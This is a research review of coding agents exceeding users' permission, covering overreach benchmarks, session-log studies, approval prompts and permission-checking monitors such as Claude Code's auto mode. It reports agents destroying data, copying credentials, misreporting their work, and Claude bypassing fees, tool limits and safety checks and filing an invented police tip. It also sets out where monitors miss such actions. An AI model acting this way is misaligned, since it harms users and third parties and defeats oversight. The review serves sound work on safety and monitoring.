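Qu and colleagues noticed while building the benchmark that agents behaved much better when the prompt spelled out what they were allowed to touch. They tested this in a pilot with 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that only one contained a block of text headed "Scope of consent". They ran Claude Code on both versions with three models.

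| Model | Overeager with the block | Overeager without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% | 17.1 points |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% | 17.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% | 11.9 points |

Overeager runs rose from zero to 13 for GLM-4.6, from three to 16 for MiniMax-M2.7, and from three to 12 for Sonnet 4.6. All three increases are statistically significant.

The effect nearly disappeared in the main benchmark, which varied five features together, including how clearly the boundary was stated. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, 14.4% of runs were overeager when the boundary was not mentioned, 12.2% when a README hinted at it and 11.8% when the prompt stated explicitly what was out of scope. The difference between the first and last conditions was 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for MiniMax-M2.7. Neither trend was significant.

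Qu and colleagues describe the smaller effect in the main set as dilution. But varying four other features makes an effect harder to detect and doesn't necessarily reduce its average size, so the mix of scenarios is a likelier cause. They assembled the pilot by hand and say its result is an upper limit for scenarios sensitive to the wording. Some scenarios in the main set also had fewer traps, so there was less overreach for a clear boundary to prevent.

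The pilot's results were also unstable. When the researchers repeated it with another seed, the rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the block was 6.6% (five runs) instead of 21.1% (16 runs). The safest reading is that an explicit boundary can make a large difference in some tasks but makes little or none on average across the benchmark. Whether a written boundary helps a permission checker, rather than the agent, is a separate question.

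The experiment also affects how to interpret other benchmarks. If a benchmark's prompt lists exactly what the agent may do, the benchmark measures whether the agent follows instructions. In real requests, developers rarely say what an assistant may do, as Tang and colleagues found.

### How reliable the verdicts are

A rule-based program, not a language model, decides whether a run hit a trap. Two people checked it by relabeling 50 runs, 25 of which the program had flagged. They confirmed 19 of those 25, so the program's precision was 0.76. If the same proportion held throughout the benchmark, the average rate of 10.8% would fall to about 8.2%.

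The paper gives two explanations for the six errors. The main text attributes them all to one kind of scenario, about files that change between when a program checks them and when it uses them. In these scenarios, a rule could fire because the record of files after the run was empty. The appendix adds that the annotators found some forbidden actions defensible in context. The researchers can fix the empty-record bug, but better software won't settle disagreements about what the user had permitted.

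The bug alone doesn't explain the results. In the second set of runs, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 62 of 500 scenarios, and 11 of those were of the faulty kind. Discarding all 11 would lower its rate from 12.4% to 10.2%.

The program's recall was 1.00, so it also appears to have missed no overreach, but the check was too weak to establish that. The annotators saw only the first 200 characters of the prompt, the program's verdict, the traps that had fired and whether the agent had completed the task. They could hardly have found an overreach that the program had missed, and seeing its verdict may have made them more inclined to agree.

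### Why these are not everyday rates

Every scenario contains a trap, because the researchers designed it that way. Most ordinary tasks presumably don't leave the only copy of a production password in a folder of trash. The rate in everyday work depends on how often such situations come up:

everyday rate = share of tasks that contain a trap × share of those in which the agent falls into it

The benchmark estimates how often an agent falls into a trap, but not how often ordinary tasks contain one. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one ordinary task in 50 contained a comparable trap and that an agent fell into 12% of them. It would then overreach in 0.24% of tasks. A monitor's designers therefore shouldn't use 10.8%, or any other rate in the table, as the base rate of overreach.

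The true figure could also be higher than such a calculation suggests. The rules detect only traps somebody thought of in advance, and the agents had only five or ten minutes per task, while a long session gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong. The figures are also shares of runs, not of actions.

One rough comparison comes from ordinary work rather than scenarios built to tempt the agent. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by Transluce, a research lab, which found "severe monitor evasion" in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Evading a monitor is not the same as exceeding the user's permission, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents overreach.

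### Searching for the worst cases

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deliberately searched for the harmless-looking tasks that most often lead a given agent to overreach, so its rates are even further from everyday ones. The researchers combined the 24 kinds of overreach with five ways of expressing permission, from silence to an explicit ban, which gave 120 combinations. After each batch of runs, their software chose the combinations that had triggered the most overreach so far more often, while still trying every kind at least 15 times. It also added one or two small changes to the prompt or the files to put pressure on the agent.

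Of 10,000 runs across four products and five models, 19.51% were overeager. The rate ranged from 4.80% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.20% for OpenHands with GLM-5. These figures depend on the search as well as the agents, because a more effective search would have produced higher rates.

OpenHands had the lowest overreach rates in the first benchmark and the single highest rate in the second. The reversal also appears when the models are similar. On MiniMax-M2 in the second benchmark, OpenHands overreached about 2.4 times as often as Codex CLI, whereas on MiniMax-M2.7 in the first, its rate was 0.2% against 6.6% for Codex CLI. In both studies the product mattered more than the model, but the products ranked differently, so neither ranking is a sound basis for deciding how closely to monitor a particular agent.

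The second study also defines overreach more broadly. Besides the specific traps, it has a general rule that flags an agent for adding or deleting files the scenario didn't provide for. Agents routinely add tests to bug fixes, so such a rule could count a new test file as overreach.

In one of its examples, the user asked for a database migration and told the agent to reuse the existing configuration. All four products opened a file called .envrc, which held live production credentials, and copied the connection details into files or logs. The researchers count opening the file as out of scope, but the instruction to reuse the configuration arguably permits it. Copying the credentials is the clearer fault, because the script could have referred to them by a variable name and kept them out of the saved files.

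### Unintended actions on real websites

Agents have also exceeded their permissions outside sandboxes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases the company found among its Claude models into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies.

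Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the server belonged to a university, the fee was for a state agency's database, and the form was a police department's tip page, which Claude filled in with an invented tip. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, which arose in its cybersecurity tests.

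The report shows that such actions happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often. As Rijo points out, Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The cases found also depend on where the company looked. Anthropic began its review in July 2026 with cybersecurity evaluations, which ask the model to attack a test system. It then widened the review to other runs with possible internet access, including tests that give Claude real tasks on the web, and was still reviewing lower-risk transcripts when it published the report. Many of these runs were probably not coding work.

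The workarounds are hard for a relevance monitor to catch. An agent that needs a record from a database has an obvious reason to request it, whether or not it pays the fee. An agent that reaches a page through a URL shortener is fetching a page, just as it does when it looks up a date library's documentation. These actions are wrong because the agent got around a restriction. A monitor that can see the trajectory could look for that pattern, such as a refusal followed by a different route to the same data, without judging how well the request fits the task.

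Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software reliably catches such behavior. Users whose agents have to install packages and read documentation would find it harder to cut off that access. According to Rijo, the company says the software blocked every case in the report. That result measures only how often the software misses incidents Anthropic already knew about. Measuring the false-positive rate would require running the software on ordinary work, where agents use git, package managers and the web all the time.

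## How often users object to extra work

Users rarely write down in advance what an agent may do, so their reactions are some of the best evidence of where the permitted scope ends. If a developer tells an agent to undo an edit, the edit was probably outside that scope or close to its edge. Silence or a click on "approve" is harder to interpret.

### Finding objections in session logs

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for moments when a developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in code editors and about 8,300 on the command line. The logs run from September 2024 to April 2026 and come from developers who chose to make them public.

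The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session whole because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only alongside an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, the model had to write a short account and support it with quotations. This produced 29,896 records, but many were unsound. In some, the model had flagged behavior that didn't bother the developer. In others, it had marked work as not done because the log didn't show it. In a second pass, the model checked each account against its quotations and kept 16,118 records (53.9%), which the researchers call episodes.

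Two experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. Annotators also rated how completely the method covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

The model then labeled what went wrong in each episode. About 30% of episodes have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
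| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

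### Objections per session

The researchers call the second-to-last category "self-initiated overreach". Its rate per session is:

16,118 episodes × 10.20% ≈ 1,640 episodes

1,640 episodes ÷ 20,574 sessions ≈ 8 per 100 sessions

The share of sessions with such an objection is somewhat lower, because one session can contain several. A session was more likely to have an episode of any kind if the previous session in the same repository had one (51.9%) than if it did not (33.6%). These figures imply that about four in ten sessions had an episode and that those sessions averaged about two episodes each.

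The category also leaves out some kinds of overreach. If an agent changes something the developer told it to leave alone, the episode counts as a broken constraint instead. In one such case, an agent repeatedly changed a cloud configuration in ways that replaced the project's user database, and the developer said this had destroyed existing users' data. But broken constraints also include matters of working style, such as asking for confirmation after being told not to, so adding all 6,200 of them to the count would overstate overreach.

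The extraction method probably lowers the count further. The model's instructions excluded failures in work the agent did on its own initiative, such as unrequested refactoring. The model evidently recorded some of these failures anyway, but it may have skipped others that developers complained about.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 51% of whom gave "changed more than requested" as a reason for stepping in while an agent works. Only misunderstanding the task (65%) and choosing a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) were more common reasons. The two studies are compatible because, at 8 objections per 100 sessions, a developer who runs one session a day would object about twice a month, often enough to remember it in a survey.

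### Questions and narrow tasks

One common kind of overreach is making edits when the user only asked a question. For example, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent assumed landscape was a mistake and changed the whole document to 4:3, but the developer wanted every slide in 16:9 landscape.

Agents get many chances to make this error. Baumann and colleagues found that users asked for help understanding existing code or behavior in 18.2% of SWE-chat prompts, making it the most common specific purpose.

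*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measures how often agents edit files in response to a question, whether or not anyone objects. Lim and Neo cut off 100 real SWE-chat sessions partway through, then had a model play the user for up to three more exchanges, asking only "how" and "why" questions. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files in 6 of the 100 cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31.

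Another model judged whether a change had occurred, and a person who checked ten of its judgments agreed with seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which counted as changes under the written rules but which the person did not count. Excluding such edits would cut the rates roughly in half, though ten cases are too few for a precise correction. The simulated users also only asked questions, so the results can't be used as rates for ordinary sessions.

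A question is sometimes a polite request. The developer in the pagination example from an earlier section had written "could we paginate?" and complained only about how the agent implemented it. Anthropic tells the classifier in auto mode to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not a directive. This protects users who only want an answer, but it could also delay work for users who meant it as a request.

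The other common pattern is widening a narrow task, for instance by adding infrastructure or changing the architecture when the developer asked for neither. Tang and colleagues also labeled 39.29% of the overreach episodes as misreadings of the developer's intent.

In one episode, an agent was asked for a minimal database change, allowing empty values in one column, and produced a full migration workflow. The researchers classed this as a broken constraint because they treated the request's narrow scope as an instruction. If the request had been worded slightly differently, the same extra work could have counted as self-initiated overreach.

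### Cost, setting and trend

In 90.50% of episodes of all kinds, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of those 11 involved an agent crossing an explicit authorization boundary, for example by rewriting the version history and deleting uncommitted work.

Overreach may be somewhat more harmful than the average episode. The researchers used the "effort and trust" label only for mistakes that never reached the project, whereas an unrequested edit changes the project as soon as the agent makes it. They classed the slide episode as damage that was easy to reverse. But severity was the hardest label to assign, and the model matched the experts' severity label in only 64% of test cases.

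The table's percentages imply about 10 objections to overreach per 100 sessions in editors and about 5 per 100 on the command line, even though command-line sessions contain more user messages. Developers tend to work more closely with an agent in an editor, so they may notice extra work sooner. On the command line they delegate broader tasks, which leaves more room for acceptable unrequested work. The two groups also used different agents for different jobs, so the logs aren't enough to determine how much each explanation contributes.

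Users raised fewer objections on the command line, but damage there more often reached further. Among episodes that damaged something, 7.82% of command-line cases affected an external system, such as a live deployment, compared with 1.60% in editors. For damage to other parts of the project, such as its version history, the figures were 31.03% on the command line and 12.70% in editors.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, and so did the share of episodes that involved overreach, although the decline in share was not statistically significant on the command line alone. The shares that involved broken constraints and misreported work rose. Overreach may have fallen because models improved, but the same trend would appear if developers had begun checking less of what agents did.

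### What silence can mean

Suppose an agent fixes a date parser and also renames three unrelated functions, and the user doesn't comment. The user might like the new names, might not have noticed them, or might have changed them back by hand.

Such silence seems to be common. In 14.97% of the 13,778 records that Tang and colleagues rejected, the model criticized the agent for an unrequested action without quoting any objection from the developer. That is about 2,060 records, more than the 1,640 episodes in which a developer did object. The model had been instructed to leave such cases out, so the count covers only those it included anyway.

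Much of this silence can reasonably be read as consent. Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. People who object this readily would probably mention an unwanted edit if they saw one. Tang and colleagues also expect developers to object explicitly to overreach more consistently than to small coding errors, which they can fix themselves.

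The count depends heavily on the definition. Baumann and colleagues' 46% covers corrections, rejections and reports of failure in general. Tang and colleagues found only about 5 episodes per 100 user messages on the command line, but they required documented evidence that the agent had departed from an instruction or an intention. A looser standard would probably raise the figure of 8 objections per 100 sessions.

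But developers can reject work without saying so. They took over in 13.33% of overreach episodes with a visible resolution. That was the highest rate for any category, compared with 5.52% for all episodes. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to roll back. Their method records nothing if the developer clicks it without comment.

SWE-chat links sessions to the code that developers eventually committed, so it captures some of these silent rejections. Before committing, developers deleted about 30% of the code that agents wrote. Much of that code was presumably faulty or abandoned, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how much extra work was unwanted. But it suggests that developers reject a lot of code without saying so in the conversation.

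Developers may also stop looking closely. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects did not rise over the period.

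Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains why some reviewers became more approving, partly because those reviewers also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers approve more and comment less when they find less to criticize. The study did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved.

The number of visible objections is therefore best treated as a rough lower bound on how often agents do unwanted extra work. It is only rough because some episodes are mislabeled and a developer may complain about work they had given the agent good reason to do.

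### What approvals can mean

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of these prompts are probably for routine commands, which even careful users would approve, so the high rates may not mean that users are happy with nearly everything agents propose, including the many commands they never mentioned.

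To test how careful users are, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a prepared test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

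Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the result while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Still, even if the true refusal rate were several times higher, users would approve most of the dangerous commands.

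The study allows a rough calculation of how much an approval proves. By Bayes' rule, an approval changes the odds that a command is dangerous as follows:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of dangerous commands approved ÷ share of harmless commands approved)

The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every harmless one, an approval would lower the odds that a command was dangerous by only 13.6%. For example, if one command in 100 were dangerous, about 0.87 in 100 approved commands would still be dangerous. After 50 prompts, an approval would lower the odds by only about 5%.

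A refusal is stronger evidence. The testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all prompts, which suggests that a refusal is four or five times as likely for a dangerous command as for a typical one. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different groups of people.

An approval is probably even weaker evidence that the user welcomed extra work, because the study used clearly dangerous commands and unwelcome extra work is usually harder to spot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts show a command but not its effects on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, although the script could contain anything.

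In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 36% for internet access, external services and connected tools, and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

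Many users also avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder, users give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience. The approval rate therefore covers only the actions that still trigger a prompt.

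Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans agents present, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan can reveal an extra task before the agent starts it, while a permission prompt shows a single step that may look reasonable by itself. Users also reject plans for other reasons, such as a poor design or a missing step, so the 39% doesn't measure how often agents overreach either. But a record of what users removed from plans would be better evidence of what they permit than a record of the commands they approved.

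## How monitors judge actions against the request

If users approve nearly every permission prompt, the prompts cause delay without adding much protection. Several coding agents can therefore pass the decision to a permission checker, usually a second model. The criteria the checker applies strongly affect how many benign actions it blocks.

### Four tests

A monitor can compare an action with the request in at least four ways:

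- The naming test asks whether the request mentions the file, service or resource.
- The goal test asks whether the action helps achieve what the user asked for.
- The need test asks whether the task would fail without the action.
- The authorization test asks whether the user has permitted the action.

The table applies them to the ten actions from the invented date-parser example, where the user asks only for a fix to a crash on empty text. The first seven actions are benign and the last three are overreach.

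| Action | Naming test | Goal test | Need test | Authorization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the repository for the parser | Flag | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read the import routine | Flag | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit the parser | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Edit the shared helper | Flag | Allow | Depends on the fix | Probably allow |
| Add a test with an empty string | Flag | Allow | Flag | Allow |
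| Update the changelog | Flag | Probably allow | Flag | Allow |
| Install a declared package | Flag | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Open credentials in the home directory | Flag | May allow | Flag | Flag |
| Rename unrelated functions | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Push the fix to the main branch | Flag | May allow | Flag | Flag |

The naming test works like the literal monitor in the first section, and the goal test works like the looser one. The goal test may miss the push and the credentials, and a strict version might also flag the changelog, which does nothing to stop the crash.

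The need test flags two or three benign actions, depending on which fix the agent chooses. It catches all three cases of overreach here, but it would allow the agent to use a colleague's password if that were the only way to reproduce the bug.

The authorization test makes no mistakes in the table because the table assumes the monitor knows what the user permits. A real monitor has to infer this from a short request and whatever else it can see, so in practice the authorization test may do worse than a cruder test that is easier to apply.

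### Goal tests built against injected instructions

Early goal tests were a defense against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. If the user asked for a summary of a web page, an instruction to send their notes to a stranger has nothing to do with that task, so a goal test has a good chance of catching it.

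Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a monitor on this idea. A model first extracts a list of goals from the user's messages. It then extracts the instructions in each later message, tool call and tool result, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each one contributes to each goal. For an instruction e and user goals t:

total contribution of e = Σ score(e, t), summed over all goals t

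Task Shield treats an action as misaligned only if its total score is zero. This threshold is deliberately low so that intermediate steps and reasonable attempts can pass. If the user asks for a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user asks the agent to share a budget without saying where the file is, searching recent files gets a medium score. Reading the import routine to fix the date parser should pass for the same reason, but searching for other passwords after a failed login might pass too.

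The researchers tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The strongest attack succeeded 47.69% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and 2.07% with Task Shield. When there was no attack, the agent completed 73.20% of the tasks with Task Shield and 69.07% without it. The difference is four tasks in a single trial, so it could easily be chance. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 66 tasks with or without Task Shield.

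However, a monitor can raise many false alarms without lowering completion rates much. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Task Shield independently in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* and found a "remarkably high" false-positive rate but little effect on completion. They attribute the small effect to the feedback Task Shield gives when it flags a call, which explains the problem to the agent and repeats the user's goals so that the agent can revise its plan and continue. Most of the other monitors that inspected the agent's actions had false-positive rates of about 10%, and completion fell accordingly.

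Meta's *AlignmentCheck* applies a similar test to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. It is one of three scanners in a security system called LlamaFirewall. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe the system as in use at Meta, but they call the alignment checks "still experimental". According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a proprietary dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

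*LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, running the full system of three scanners reduced the share of successful attacks from 17.6% to 1.75% and the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 42.7%. The agent lost about one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. These figures don't show how much of that loss came from AlignmentCheck.

Some newer models rarely follow injected instructions even without a monitor. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, attacks succeeded against its latest models 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks off, compared with 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The attacks differ from those in AgentDojo, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones. For models that resist injections this well, a monitor's main job is more likely to be catching an agent that goes too far while trying to help.

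### When the plan changes partway through

AgentDojo is a favorable setting for goal tests, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing the results of earlier steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks, all of which require such changes. They cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, and take an average of 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

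The most important result for coding concerns the tool filter, a defense in which a model reads the request and removes the tools it considers irrelevant before the agent starts. In the Task Shield experiments, GPT-4o completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks with this filter than without it (72.16% against 69.07%). On AgentDyn, the filter reduced its completion rate from 53.33% (32 tasks) to 8.33% (five tasks), because it removed tools that looked irrelevant to the request but became essential later. For example, a user might ask only for a purchase, but the shop might email a login code that the agent has to read.

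*NOMOS* (2026) reports that the filter also reduced completion on AgentDojo, from 79.17% to 58.33% in 48 runs without attacks, again by removing tools that the tasks needed. The paper's own system, which turns written policies into rules for individual tool calls, reduced completion by 8.3 points. Judging each call separately at least makes it possible to take account of what the agent has learned so far.

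Fixing a bug is more like the tasks in AgentDyn than those in AgentDojo, because an agent often can't know which files or commands it will need until it has looked around. A monitor that judges relevance from the request alone will probably block a lot of legitimate coding work.

*AgentTracer* (2026) reports a more encouraging false-positive rate for checks on individual steps. Its developers ran a user-intent check on logs of 100 attack-free AgentDyn runs, and it flagged 38 of 394 steps. Manual review showed that 25 of those steps did depart from what the user had asked, leaving 13 false positives among 369 legitimate steps, or 3.52%. The rate would have been 9.6% if the developers had assumed that every step in an attack-free run was legitimate. Measured false-positive rates can therefore depend heavily on whether anyone reviews the supposedly benign steps.

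Checking whether a task requires an action seems to block more legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes an audit meant to limit agents to the access a task requires. With different versions of the audit, 42% to 61% of benign AgentDojo tasks counted as completed, compared with 69.7% with the tool filter. The audit's figures probably overstate the loss, because they come from replaying old runs and counting a task as failed if the audit would have blocked it. A live agent might have found another way to complete the task.

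### Breaking the question into parts

A checker's accuracy also depends on how it reaches its answer. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) compares two methods. The first uses a single prompt to judge whether an action is misaligned. The second checks in sequence whether the tool suits the current step, whether values such as names and amounts can be traced to the request or earlier results, and whether the request leaves only one reasonable action. Like several other monitors, the second method doesn't check read-only tools.

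The single prompt intervened in 31.2% of the 326 office-task runs where the agent had done what the benchmark expected, averaged over 11 models. The three checks intervened in 13.0%. They also missed fewer of the runs with wrong actions (18.7% against 32.4%), so they weren't simply more lenient. Some of the interventions in the 13.0% may have been justified, because an agent can guess correctly when it should have asked.

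The third check would be awkward to apply to coding. The date-parser crash has two sensible fixes, and the user would probably accept either. A monitor that blocked the agent whenever it had a choice could interrupt almost any bug fix. The check makes more sense for choices that matter to the user, such as which of two similarly named databases to delete.

Coding is also difficult for monitors that look for signs of an attack. *DriftNet* (2026), a classifier trained to detect injections from an agent's trajectory, raised 14 false alarms in its test, six in coding tasks and six in web tasks. Cleanup commands, log inspection and security patches resembled what an intruder might do after breaking in. The classifier was more than 99% confident in 12 of the 14, so a slightly higher alarm threshold would not have removed most of them.

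### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented permission checker in a widely used coding agent. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action goes through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reads, text searches and code navigation. It also applies the user's own "always allow" rules, except for those broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as permission for any Python command.
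2. It allows file edits inside the project directory.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. Actions that pass this filter run immediately.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
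5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

In the date-parser example, seven of the ten actions would never reach the classifier. These are the search, the read of the import routine, the edits to the parser and the helper, the new test, the changelog entry and the unrelated renames. The installation and the push would reach the classifier. Opening the credentials could fall under either the exemption for reads or the rule for files outside the project.

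The classifier first compares an action with more than 20 block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting outside code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. It then looks for an exception. In March, the exceptions included installing packages that the project already declared and pushing to the session's working branch. Finally, it considers whether the user's own words authorize the action.

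The classifier is supposed to judge what a command will do, not how it looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the contents of the script. It treats several commands joined together as a single action, so the agent can't hide a deletion in the middle of a routine build.

### Why auto mode asks about authorization

An overeager agent is usually trying to do what the user asked, so its actions tend to pass a test of whether they serve the user's goal. Anthropic's log includes three incidents in which the action was clearly connected to the task. In the first, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In the second, an agent that wanted to share a script for debugging prepared to upload it to an outside website. In the third, an agent told to "cancel my job" tried to delete the job with the most similar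 name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

Auto mode's classifier starts by treating anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If auto mode applied that rule to every action, it would be nearly as strict as the naming test, because agents choose most files and commands themselves. Auto mode is usable because it exempts reads and project edits, and because its block rules limit which other actions need specific permission. In effect, it uses fixed rules for ordinary work and considers consent only for actions that could do real damage.

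### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: real tool calls by its employees' agents, real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and synthetic attempts to send data out.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
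| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions the fast filter has flagged, so it lowers false positives but raises misses. The figures imply that it releases about 95% of the benign actions it reviews and about 11% of the overeager ones. That looks like a good tradeoff in percentage terms, but its value depends on how common each kind of action is and how much harm a miss can do.

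The 0.4% false-positive rate corresponds to about 40 wrongly blocked calls if nearly all of the 10,000 calls were benign. Anthropic doesn't say whether the sample included reads and edits that skip the classifier. If it did, the rate among the actions the classifier judged would be higher. The calls also came from people at the company that designed the rules, and their projects and habits may suit the defaults better than other users' do.

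The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It comes from nine misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic had also used this test set to tune the fast filter, so the classifier might do worse on new cases. The set also leaves out any subtler overreach that nobody noticed.

### Mistaking weak evidence for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as overwriting a branch's history, deleting something or changing shared infrastructure. But it wrongly treated something the user had said or done as permission.

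For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). That could mean fixing a typo or removing a stray file, and it doesn't clearly permit a force-push. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as if it covered the new one. Anthropic tried to correct these errors by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

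A goal test would make the same errors more often, because it doesn't check for consent. The authorization test at least checks for the right thing, but its result depends on how much a vague sentence permits. Two careful people might disagree about that, particularly when the action is the usual way of doing what the user asked.

The classifier Anthropic released receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It excludes the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which could contain injected instructions. When Anthropic tried adding both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

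They also tried a version that removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because a command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user requested it. The user's words therefore prevent many false alarms, but when the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has typically misread those words.

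### Effects that the command doesn't show

If a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent supplies a job number, a classifier that doesn't receive tool results can't determine whether the number came from a database query or the agent made it up. The classifier may also have little information about a script that was already in the project, since it receives the command that runs the script but not the contents that the agent read.

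*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the standard command, `make clean && make`. In one project this deletes only the build folder, but in another the build instructions also delete the source code and its history. The command fits the user's goal and request in both projects, so a monitor that sees only the text has no reason to allow it in the first and block it in the second.

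The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each paired with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. Their own checker, given only the command, blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins. Giving it the full conversation reduced harm on the dangerous tasks but raised the share of blocked twins to 61.8%. They then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the checker what had changed. With that information and the conversation, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

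These tasks are unusual, since most projects don't hide deletions in their build instructions. But the results suggest that some false alarms come from uncertainty about what a command will do, and better judgment about the user's intentions won't remove those. A trial run is less useful for actions outside the project, such as sending an email or changing a live database, because a checker can't simply restore the previous state.

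### Changes since March

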